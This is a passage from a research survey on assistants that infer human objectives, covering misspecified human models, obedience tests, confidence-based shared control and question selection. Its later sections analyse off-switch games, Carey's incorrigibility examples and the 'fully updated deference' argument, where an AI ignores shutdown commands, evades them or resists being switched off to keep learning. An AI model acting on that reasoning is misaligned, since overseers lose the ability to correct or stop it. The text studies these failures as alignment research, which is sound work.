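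Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing lava. Regret was the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. Median regret was zero for every type of error, so most errors did no harm. The worst type was the one in the walking example, where the best option is not open to the person and the person has other options that the robot doesn't know about. Regret for this type averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case. When the robot's set included everything open to the person plus a better option that the person didn't have, regret averaged only 0.23.

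They also proved that expected regret is exactly zero if every pair of choice sets is as likely as the same pair with the robot's and the person's sets swapped, and if the person would make the same choice from either set. Under these conditions, swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. A gain is possible because a robot with the right choice set may still misjudge the objective. The theorem doesn't apply to the walking example, where the person would have taken the 100-metre route if it had been open.

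Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set to make the worst type of error less likely, but in another of their simulations a larger set led the robot to infer a very inaccurate objective. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people may take "goal" to mean "end". The robot's set also contained a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot treated this path as one the person had rejected, and its regret was 0.67.

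### When the person misjudges what happened

People can also give misleading feedback because they misperceive what an assistant did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, and the viewers approved. If the system links their approval to the hand's actual position, it learns that people want the hand in front of the ball.

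Lang and Forré propose linking the feedback to what the person *believed* had happened. They model a rating by adding up each feature's value to the person, multiplied by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. Suppose a viewer cares about a firm grasp and a gentle approach. If every video seems to show both or neither, a rating of 5 gives only the sum of the two values. If another video seems to show a grasp alone and gets a 3, the grasp is worth 3 and the gentle approach 2. They proved that this ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the videos vary enough to linearly span all the feature combinations that can occur.

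The method needs a model of the person's beliefs, but Lang and Forré point out that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They show that a less exact model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one allows, and they suggest building it from large AI models. So far this is theory with small examples. A belief model that leaves out a feature the person cares about could recreate the original problem.

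The assistant's own perception can also be wrong. Bobu and colleagues assumed that their robot knew exactly where the objects and the person were, so their experiments don't show how a sensor error would affect β.

### How much a wrong model of people can distort the objective

An assistant can infer the wrong preference from someone who doesn't plan far ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a grid with two rewards, where a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only one and walks to it. An assistant that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the other reward can't be much larger. In the paper's simulations, when the assistant modelled each kind of irrationality correctly, its inferences were better for some kinds than for others, but these differences were much smaller than the damage from always assuming the Boltzmann model.

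Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates if the assistant has unlimited data. The assistant correctly learns which behaviour is best for the person if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. It also ranks all other behaviour correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, although it may assume the wrong β. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but out of habit chooses water more often than coffee. The assistant will correctly bring tea, but when the tea runs out, it will bring water. A model of people as perfect optimisers tolerates no errors.

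These results don't show whether a *slightly* wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong objective. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that it can lead to a very wrong one. The paper measures the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour identically. For the Boltzmann model, and any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the objective, the distance between the inferred and true objectives can be arbitrarily close to 1, however small the error in predicted behaviour.

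If tea is worth 0.002 more than coffee to someone and β is 1, they choose tea 50.05% of the time. A habit that lowers this to 49.95% makes the assistant infer the opposite preference. The mistake is harmless if the person hardly cares which they get. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses almost at random (a low β) would produce the same percentages, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the difference in value.

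The paper also examines errors in the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose an assistant assumes a factor of 0.90. It could add a reward of 900 points for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later, and its predictions wouldn't change, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. If the person's factor is 0.91, the two together amount to a penalty of 10 points for visiting the kitchen. If both were a thousand times as large, that penalty would be 10,000 points. The paper proves that if the discount factor is wrong at all, no limit below 0.5 on the distance holds. It proves the same for errors about what actions lead to.

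The paper mentions that an assistant could avoid some of these errors by excluding such strange reward functions from its hypothesis space, but warns that the true one must stay in. Narrowing the hypothesis space to protect against a wrong model of people therefore makes a missing objective more likely.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose inferred objective has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This person would need peculiar habits at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice.

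Their positive result limits the average error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average K(true behaviour, model)

Here θ̃ is the inferred objective, θ* is the true one and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as θ changes. If c = 2 and the average divergence is 0.05, the average squared error is at most 0.05. The result requires c to be above zero everywhere, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Under the Boltzmann model, c is small when β is low, so the bound is weakest for people whose behaviour only loosely reflects what they want.

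Hong and colleagues also tested this with recordings of ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The assistant had to infer the landing pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them. Its estimate steadily improved as its model of the players changed in steps from near-perfect play to that policy.

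The two papers are consistent, since one considers the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions and the other considers an average under stricter conditions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticises those conditions, especially the assumption that a single objective fits the data best, which it says is false in most real cases. The landing test was also easy, because the objective was a single number whose true value lay within the range considered, and the model of people improved by moving straight towards the correct one. The test supports work on better models of people, but it doesn't show how an assistant would behave if the true objective were missing.

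### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an assistant that knows nothing about how people choose. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the assistant already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

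For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. For example, three explanations fit perfectly when someone walks to A: they want to reach A and plan well, they want to stay away from A and always choose the worst action for doing so, or they want nothing and walk there regardless.

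The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity, because flipping the signs of both β and all action values leaves its predictions unchanged. The methods in the earlier sections avoid it by allowing only β ≥ 0. This assumes that people tend to choose what they want, which is sensible but does not come from the data. Similarly, an assistant can always explain a poor fit by keeping a known objective and assuming the person plans in a stranger way.

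When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They proved that, in any reasonable programming language, explanations such as "the person wants nothing and does this regardless" are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also barely changes the program's length.

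They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of their social security number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the wrong explanations.

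The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the largest regret possible. If the assistant can bring tea or coffee, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst case.

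People nevertheless judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. An assistant could use such assumptions too, for example that someone who groans after dropping a cup didn't mean to drop it. A few assumptions might be enough for the assistant to learn the rest from data, but nobody has shown which ones. Hong and colleagues mention earlier work that tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

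Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. These objectives are exact opposites but lead to the same action.

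If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which explanation is right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below one half. But this works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and establishing what the parts of a human brain represent is much harder. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would be easier, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting her behaviour would also require normative assumptions.

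## Giving control back to the person

An assistant that suspects a gap in its hypothesis space often can't tell from behaviour alone what has gone wrong. It can still stop acting on its own estimate of the person's objective and let the person decide. The person may know what they want even if it is missing from that space, and the assistant doesn't have to work out what it is. A robot can carry out orders literally, give the person more control, or let them switch it off, but it then gives up whatever its own judgement could have added.

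### What a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies this trade-off in a repeated game. In each round, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or picks another. The robot has to infer from the orders how much weight the person gives each feature. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the robot earns on average, under the person's true objective, than it would by always obeying.

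Suppose someone prefers decaf but presses the wrong button on one order in ten, and getting decaf is worth 1 more to them than getting the wrong drink. An obedient robot brings the wrong drink a tenth of the time. A robot that has learned the preference always brings decaf, so its obedience is 0.9 and its autonomy advantage is 0.1.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one, provided it acts on the average of its posterior over the weights. Obeying every order is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot can gain more over an obedient one in the long run, but it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

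A missing feature can make the autonomy advantage negative. Suppose decaf is worth 3 to the person and a large cup is worth 1, but the robot has a feature only for cup size. For two days the menu offers a small decaf and a large regular coffee, and the person orders the small decaf. On the third day it offers a large decaf and a small regular, and the person orders the large decaf. The robot has now seen two orders for a small cup and one for a large cup. It concludes that the person likes small cups, so it brings the small regular. The person gets a drink worth 0 instead of 4, so the autonomy advantage in that round is −4.

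In their simulations, Milli and colleagues gave each person ten random weights and a choice of ten actions. Their β is a temperature, which divides the values instead of multiplying them, so their setting of 2 is β = 0.5 in the Boltzmann model given earlier. An action worth 1 more than another is then about 1.65 times as likely. Robots with missing features disobeyed more often than they should have, and some would have done better to obey every order. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the largest possible advantage.

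Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward too many features rather than too few. But a richer hypothesis space makes any remaining gap harder to notice, as the patrolling guard in the previous section shows.

### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. It relies on a robot that uses *maximum likelihood*, which means that it picks the weights under which the orders are most probable and ignores any prior. After a single order, such a robot can usually find weights that make the order the best action, so it obeys. The exception is a *dominated* order, which is not the best action under any weights. If the robot has the right features and people rarely give dominated orders, it should follow almost every first order. The test works as follows:

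1. The robot obeys the first ten orders.
2. It treats each of the ten as if it were the first, estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether it would have followed the order.
3. If the proportion it would have followed is well below one, it stays obedient for good. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimated weights.

Suppose the coffee menu has three sizes, and each day one size, chosen at random, is the decaf. When the person orders a medium decaf, no weight on size can explain the choice, because a robot that values size would bring the large and one that dislikes it would bring the small. In the long run, the robot would have followed only about two thirds of the orders. The chance that ten orders include no medium is under 2%, so the robot would almost certainly notice within ten orders that something is wrong.

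In the simulations, a robot with this test earned more reward than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. A wrong β doesn't disrupt the test, because it rescales all the estimated weights equally and leaves the best action unchanged.

The test cannot detect every missing feature, though. If the menu has only two sizes, the robot can explain either order by putting some weight on size, so it passes the trial without a feature for decaf. More generally, a robot with at least n − 1 features can explain any single order among n actions, unless the features line up in some special way. In a task with ten actions and ten features, like the simulated one, a robot missing one feature would still have nine, so it would pass every time, even if the person cared about little besides the missing feature.

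False alarms are less serious. If 5% of a person's orders are dominated slips, 40% of ten-order trials include at least one. A strict robot would then stay obedient unnecessarily, but it would lose only the advantage of acting autonomously.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a counterexample in which the robot's error is in how it represents actions. The person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot treats the two as one and always performs the worse one. It predicts every order, passes the trial and then does the wrong thing from then on. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

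### Sharing the controls according to confidence

Milli and colleagues' robot decides once, after ten orders, whether to rely on its own model. In shared autonomy, the robot can instead adjust the person's share of control from moment to moment. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) does this for a robot arm that a person steers with a keyboard. Each candidate objective is a cost function, so Θ can contain goals, such as a spot on the table, and skills, such as pouring from a cup.

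The robot estimates a separate β for each candidate:

β̂ = t k / (2 (λ + wasted cost))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions of the robot's movement, and λ is a constant that comes from the prior on β. To find the wasted cost, the robot adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing, then subtracts the cost of the lowest-cost path from start to finish. The formula resembles the one for a single push, but it includes t because a longer path gives the person more chances to waste effort.

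The robot then finds the most probable candidate and blends its own best action for that candidate with the person's command:

movement = α × person's command + (1 − α) × robot's action, with α = min(1, 1/β̂)

α is the person's share of control. Suppose ten steps have passed and k = 7. If λ and the wasted cost add up to 7, β̂ is 5 and the person keeps a 20% share. If they add up to 70, β̂ is 0.5 and the person has full control.

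Full control therefore begins at β̂ = 1. Like the threshold for demonstrations, this value depends on the units of cost, so the designer has to scale the costs sensibly beforehand.

Basing the shares of control on the posterior would be a mistake. Suppose a rule gives the robot no control when two goals are equally probable, full control when one is certain, and a proportional share in between. On the ten-step walk to C, the posterior on A reaches 0.999, so the robot would get 99.8% of the control and use it to go to A. Basing the shares on β would leave the person in charge, because the value of β that best fits the same steps is zero for both goals.

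Zurek and colleagues saw the same thing when they moved a simulated arm along the best path to a goal the assistant didn't know. The posterior on one of the known goals soon approached 1, which would have cut the person's share of control to zero, but the confidence in both known goals stayed low enough to leave the person in full control. They argue that any rule based only on the posterior would fail in this way.

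### Eleven people steer a simulated arm

The pandemic prevented tests on a real arm, so 11 people steered a simulated one. They had to reach a goal in Θ, reach a goal outside Θ, and pour from a cup, with both the pouring location and the pouring skill missing from Θ. They did each task with confidence-based help, with no help, and with an older method that gives the robot more control as the arm approaches the inferred goal.

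Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task. The robot used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a new cost function, a neural network, from these demonstrations. It added the function to Θ and inferred it in the same way as the others. The participants then repeated both tasks.

The table shows the results of confidence-based help. Effort is the number of key presses, and error is the squared difference from a path that participants saw beforehand. The p-values for the comparison with the older method combine data from both unknown tasks.

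| Task | Effort | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Lower than with no help (p < 0.0001), at most 0.065 worse than the older method | Lower than with no help (p = 0.0013), at most 0.26 worse than the older method |
| Unknown goal, before demonstrations | Lower than with the older method (p = 0.0005), at most 0.035 worse than no help | Lower than with the older method (p = 0.005), at most 1.4 worse than no help |
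| Unknown skill, before demonstrations | Lower than with the older method (p = 0.0005), at most 0.03 worse than no help | Lower than with the older method (p = 0.005), at most 4.5 worse than no help |
| Unknown goal, after demonstrations | Lower than with no help | No improvement over no help |
| Unknown skill, after demonstrations | Lower than with no help | No separate test reported |

The second and third rows show that when the objective was missing, giving control back made the arm about as good as one that offered no help. Its only advantage over the older method was that it didn't pull people towards the wrong goal. Consistent with this, participants rated every method poorly on the unknown tasks, except the confidence-based one after it had learned from their demonstrations.

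The study also measured how smoothly the arm moved. The older method scored best on the pouring task, even though it moved the arm to the wrong goal and kept people from pouring.

The "at most" figures are less reassuring than they look because Zurek and colleagues don't explain why they chose these margins, and the margin for pouring is 17 times as wide as the one for the known goal. Participants also gave their demonstrations at a fixed point in the schedule, so the study doesn't show whether low confidence would have made the robot ask at the right moment.

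Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wants a known goal but gives very noisy input could be mistaken for someone attempting a new task. A person with a severe tremor might therefore get the least help from the robot arm, even though they need it most.

### Returning control while proposing new goals

*Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harm wrong help can do. Thirteen people steered a robot through household tasks with several steps. They succeeded in 76% of attempts with full manual control, but in only 40% and 45% with two older goal-inference methods, which guess the target object from the person's movements. With the paper's own system, they succeeded in 89%. That system offers help only when several runs of a vision-language model agree on what the person wants, and it takes over only if the person confirms.

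*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the return of control with a search for the missing goal. A language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven, and the robot compares the person's joystick input with the movement it would make for each. If the input points more than 90 degrees away from all of these movements, the person gets full control. The language model then proposes new goals, taking into account that the earlier ones did not match the input.

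The 90-degree limit is lenient. If the proposed goals lie in four directions at right angles, any movement across the table is within 45 degrees of one of them, so the robot would never conclude that a goal was missing. The robot starts to help only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and even then its own action makes up just 10% of the movement, which is the main reason wrong help does little harm.

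Fu and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm with 12 people. On tasks for which the robot had no prepared skills, everyone succeeded by the third attempt, compared with about 67% when people used a rival system and told it their goal in words. People succeeded about as often and as quickly as they did with direct control, but they spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system. The study doesn't report how often the robot was right to give control back.

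### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

Researchers also disagree about whether a robot that is uncertain about the person's objective will let the person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives the person the chance to switch it off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good the plan is for them.

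Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the plan being worth 10 and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 7 on average if they always decide correctly, because they will stop the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

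A robot that is certain has no incentive to let a person stop it. If it is sure that the plan is worth 10, and assigns a 5% chance to the person stopping it by mistake, waiting for the person's decision is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10. Acting without waiting can be the right choice. In the paper's example, a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

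### How a robot becomes certain and stops asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. To illustrate what can happen, suppose a robot porter in the walker example has the walker's luggage and can take it ahead to A. Doing so is worth 1 to someone heading for A and −1 to anyone else. Leaving the luggage in place is worth 0. The porter knows only goals A and B, and expects people to answer a request for permission wrongly 1% of the time. The walker heads towards C.

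| Steps towards C | Posterior on A | Porter's estimate of the value of acting at once | Porter's estimate of the value of asking first | Posterior on A if the person says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.879 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.244 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.912 |

From the seventh step on, the porter takes the luggage to A without asking, even though doing so has a true value of −1 throughout. If the person objects after the tenth step, the porter is still 91% sure about A and treats the objection as a slip.

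Carey's main examples involve a programming error. They use *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), an older name for the assistance games described earlier. A risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest, and a safe one is worth 1 to everyone. In 10% of robots, a sign error turns the −50 into 54, so these robots always take the risky action. The loss of 50 then occurs in 5% of cases. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95%, the average result is −1.05.

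A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because a faulty robot expects to do better by continuing. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action first and then shut down any robot that ignores the order, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can, and the loss returns.

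Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot with a correct model shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward only makes up for what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, its behaviour depends on whether avoiding the command leaves it slightly worse or slightly better off. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the robot's model is wrong.

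### The problem of fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another weakness: if the robot has another way to learn what the person wants, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also covers this in its conditions for deference, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes it central to an argument about very capable AI.

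Suppose an AI assigns equal probability to two objectives and can satisfy only one of them. Acting on a guess is worth 0.5 on average. Letting people switch it off is worth 0.6, because they will then pursue the right objective themselves, though less skilfully. But if the AI can avoid being switched off and study people until it identifies the right objective, pursuing that objective is worth 1. The AI can therefore calculate before it has learned anything that, by its own estimates, resisting is the best option.

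If one of the two objectives is right, people may be glad of the result. If the true objective is a third one, the AI studies people until it settles on a wrong candidate. It then pursues that candidate, although people would have achieved 0.6 without the AI.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) presents an exchange about this argument between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the true one a prior probability of zero. He added that if the AI's objective were only slightly wrong, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

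Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it isn't certain. He expects any learning rule that people can write today to end up far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

Russell's condition is hard to meet in the systems described so far. A robot arm with three features assigns zero probability to every preference about a fourth, and its designers may not know which feature is missing. But Arbital's conclusion also depends on the AI never becoming less confident that the true objective is on its list. If the porter gave the uniform catch-all from the earlier section a prior of 1%, its posterior on A would never exceed about 0.7 on the walk to C, and it would keep asking.

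This doesn't settle the matter for a very capable AI. Arbital objects that an AI will update any explicit doubt like the rest of its beliefs. If a wrong candidate objective predicted people's behavior well enough, the AI would assign less probability to the catch-all and stop deferring.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes milder failures, in games where there are many rounds, the person makes mistakes, or asking carries a penalty. In each case, the agent's best policy can be to ignore an instruction to shut down or to act without asking. But an agent with more rounds ahead typically drops the rejected plan and proposes another, and giving the person a third answer, "wait", makes the agent willing to shut down again. In these games, however, the true objective is among the agent's candidates. The porter, whose candidates didn't include it, would have gone ahead with the plan that the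 person rejected.

### When the person can't take over in time

Handing over control helps only if the person notices and has time to act. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that people can't see a robot's belief about their goal. If a box of tissues and a cup lie in the same direction, someone who wants the cup won't discover that the robot is heading for the tissues until its path turns away from the cup, and by then they need a large correction. The paper proposes movements that reveal the robot's guess earlier.

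In fast traffic there may be no time to hand over control. At the speed used in Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn test, the robot car would travel 42 metres if a passenger took two seconds to understand the situation and take the wheel. That is nearly twice the car's shortest stopping distance, so it would have to brake by itself.

Some people use a robot because they can't do the task alone, so giving them full control helps them little. Even the able-bodied participants in Liu and colleagues' study failed about a quarter of the tasks under manual control.

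### When the order is a mistake

An obedient robot also carries out the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. In the test by Ruan and colleagues, a programmer asks for a package that is already installed. The programmer wants a working program and won't get one from an assistant that simply obeys.

A person who reasons well can still give a bad order, because the assistant may know something they don't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), someone wants to delete files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. Running the code on the wrong version can crash the computer. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint plan can have the assistant sometimes act without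 asking.

An assistant that suspects it is missing an objective faces a difficult choice when an order fits none of its candidates, because the order could reveal a new objective or be a mistake. A coffee machine can obey because a mistake would only waste a cup of coffee, but a car shouldn't obey a toddler at the controls because a mistake could injure someone.

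## Asking the person and learning what was missing

An assistant that suspects a gap in its hypothesis space can ask the person about it. But the usual methods choose questions based on the objectives already in that space, so they tend not to pick questions that would reveal a missing one.

### Why an informative question can miss the gap

The standard method picks the question whose answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most, measured by the entropy H of its belief:

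value of a question = H(belief now) − average H(belief after the answer)

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* uses this rule for its cooking robot, BALI. If the robot can't tell whether someone wants oatmeal or a parfait, it may ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled. Suppose the person wants a chilled soup, which the robot hasn't considered, and the robot expects the answer "chilled" from 95% of people who want a parfait and 5% of those who want oatmeal. When the person truthfully says "chilled", the robot's probability for a parfait rises from 0.5 to 0.95. BALI may recover because its language model keeps proposing new dishes, but a robot with a fixed list would fetch yogurt for a parfait.

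BALI asks only when its entropy exceeds the cost of interrupting. That cost is highest just after a question and then declines. A robot that followed this rule with a fixed list would soon stop asking on the walk to C, like the porter in the previous section.

An assistant can ask which candidate is right ("Are you going to A or B?"), whether any of them is ("Are you going to one of these two places?"), or what the list leaves out ("Where are you going?"). The second question has zero value for an assistant without a catch-all hypothesis. The assistant expects a "yes" whether the person wants A or B, so the answer can't shift its belief between them, and an assistant that picks questions by maximising their value will never ask it.

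A catch-all changes this. The table uses the uniform catch-all from the earlier section, with a prior of 1%. It assumes that people answer wrongly 1% of the time, and that someone who wants neither A nor B picks one at random if told to choose.

| Steps towards C | Value of "A or B?" (nats) | Value of "One of these two?" (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
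| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

By the third step, the yes-or-no question is better. After ten steps neither is worth much, because the assistant is already almost sure that the person wants something else. Only the open question can reveal what that is, and the formula can't be used to calculate its value unless someone lists the possible answers and their probabilities.

Questions that show two trajectories and ask which is better have the same blind spot. The robot arm, for example, has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. If two trajectories differ only in how close they come to the person, the robot's model gives each answer a probability of one half whatever its weights are, so the question appears uninformative. But if she picks the more distant trajectory ten times in a row, the model gave that a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A designer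 who wants to find missing features should therefore include some pairs that the model rates as uninformative. Such pairs are hard to choose because they must differ in something the person cares about that the model doesn't include.

### Teaching a robot a new feature

Bobu and colleagues designed a way for people to answer the open question by moving the robot. In feature expansive reward learning, the 2021 method mentioned earlier, a push that gives a low β starts the following procedure:

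1. The person guides the arm through several *feature traces*. Each trace starts where the missing feature is strong and ends where it is absent. To teach the robot about a laptop, they hold its hand above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance.
2. A neural network learns to assign each arm position a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
3. The robot adds the network to its features, with a weight of zero.
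4. It goes back to the original push, uses it to set the new weight, and replans.

The network learns from pairs of positions, using the Bradley-Terry model with the network's output as the score. Each position on a trace should have more of the feature than every later one, so a trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 pairs. The starting points of different traces should also have equal values, and so should the end points. Ten such traces give 7,500 comparisons in total. These are far from independent, since they come from ten movements, but they all concern a single feature, whereas a demonstration of the whole task shows only the compromise between all the features.

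To set the weight, the robot applies the update rule for corrections at full strength, normally to the new feature alone.

Bobu and colleagues first had someone familiar with the method teach six features to a real robot arm. They tested the trained networks at 10,000 arm positions, many far from the traces. The errors were much smaller than those of untrained networks, and for most features they fell with more traces. The networks learned the hardest feature, a penalty for passing between two objects, only roughly.

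The networks had trouble when they received both positions and orientations, because irrelevant inputs happened to vary along with the feature. The researchers therefore gave each network only one or the other, choosing based on the feature they were teaching. A designer who doesn't know which feature is missing would have to guess which inputs to include.

They then compared the method with a network that learned the whole objective from demonstrations, on three tasks, each missing one feature. The new method learned an objective closer to the true one regardless of the amount of data (p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more positions than the traces. It also produced better paths (p = 0.0001), but this advantage was much smaller. Based on the F statistics, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in the objective's error and only 2.5% of the variation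 in path quality.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds later taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Objectives that included these features still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert also supplied the corrections that set the weights.

The researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can work out what the robot lacks. Someone who has just pushed the arm probably knows why, but Bobu and colleagues point out that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach by moving an arm. And if β was low only because the push was clumsy, the robot will ask the person to teach a feature that doesn't exist.

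*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches the features one at a time and then demonstrates how to combine them. This makes the demonstrations easier to interpret, but someone must know in advance which features to teach.

### Asking about features that people neglected

The two 2026 methods by Merker and colleagues help with features that people neglect when they teach, but only if those features are already on the robot's list.

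In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot uses the variation between demonstrations to compare every possible set of neglected features (16 sets if there are four features). If the observed variation in laptop distance is five times as common among simulated people who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it, the odds that the person neglected the laptop rise fivefold. The robot says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for demonstrations that take that distance into account. It uses the new demonstrations for the laptop and the old ones for everything else.

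The prior comes from GPT-5.2, a language model that judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. In simulations, this kept the robot from asking about irrelevant objects such as an apple and a fork. But Merker and colleagues instructed the model to reject a feature whenever its relevance was unclear. If someone has an unusual reason for keeping coffee away from the apple, the filter removes a feature they care about from the list, and the robot is then missing it.

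Twelve people then taught a physical robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they either heard which feature the robot was unsure about, watched the robot's current path, or received no guidance. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the robot's performance, measured as a share of the range between the worst and best available trajectories.

| Guidance | Change in performance |
|---|---|
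| The robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| The robot shows its path | −0.016 |
| None | −0.018 |

Most of this benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When it weighted old and new demonstrations equally, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, about as bad as the alternatives. When it assumed in all three conditions that people had concentrated on the neglected feature, the differences were no longer significant. That assumption is justified only if the robot has told people what to concentrate on, because people who had only watched its path often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn.

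*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. Before asking, the robot edits its belief by keeping what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discarding what it believed about the neglected ones, and assuming that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. The standard formula then selects trajectories that differ in the neglected features, because the remaining uncertainty is about those features. In simulations, editing the belief improved performance over standard question selection by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up.

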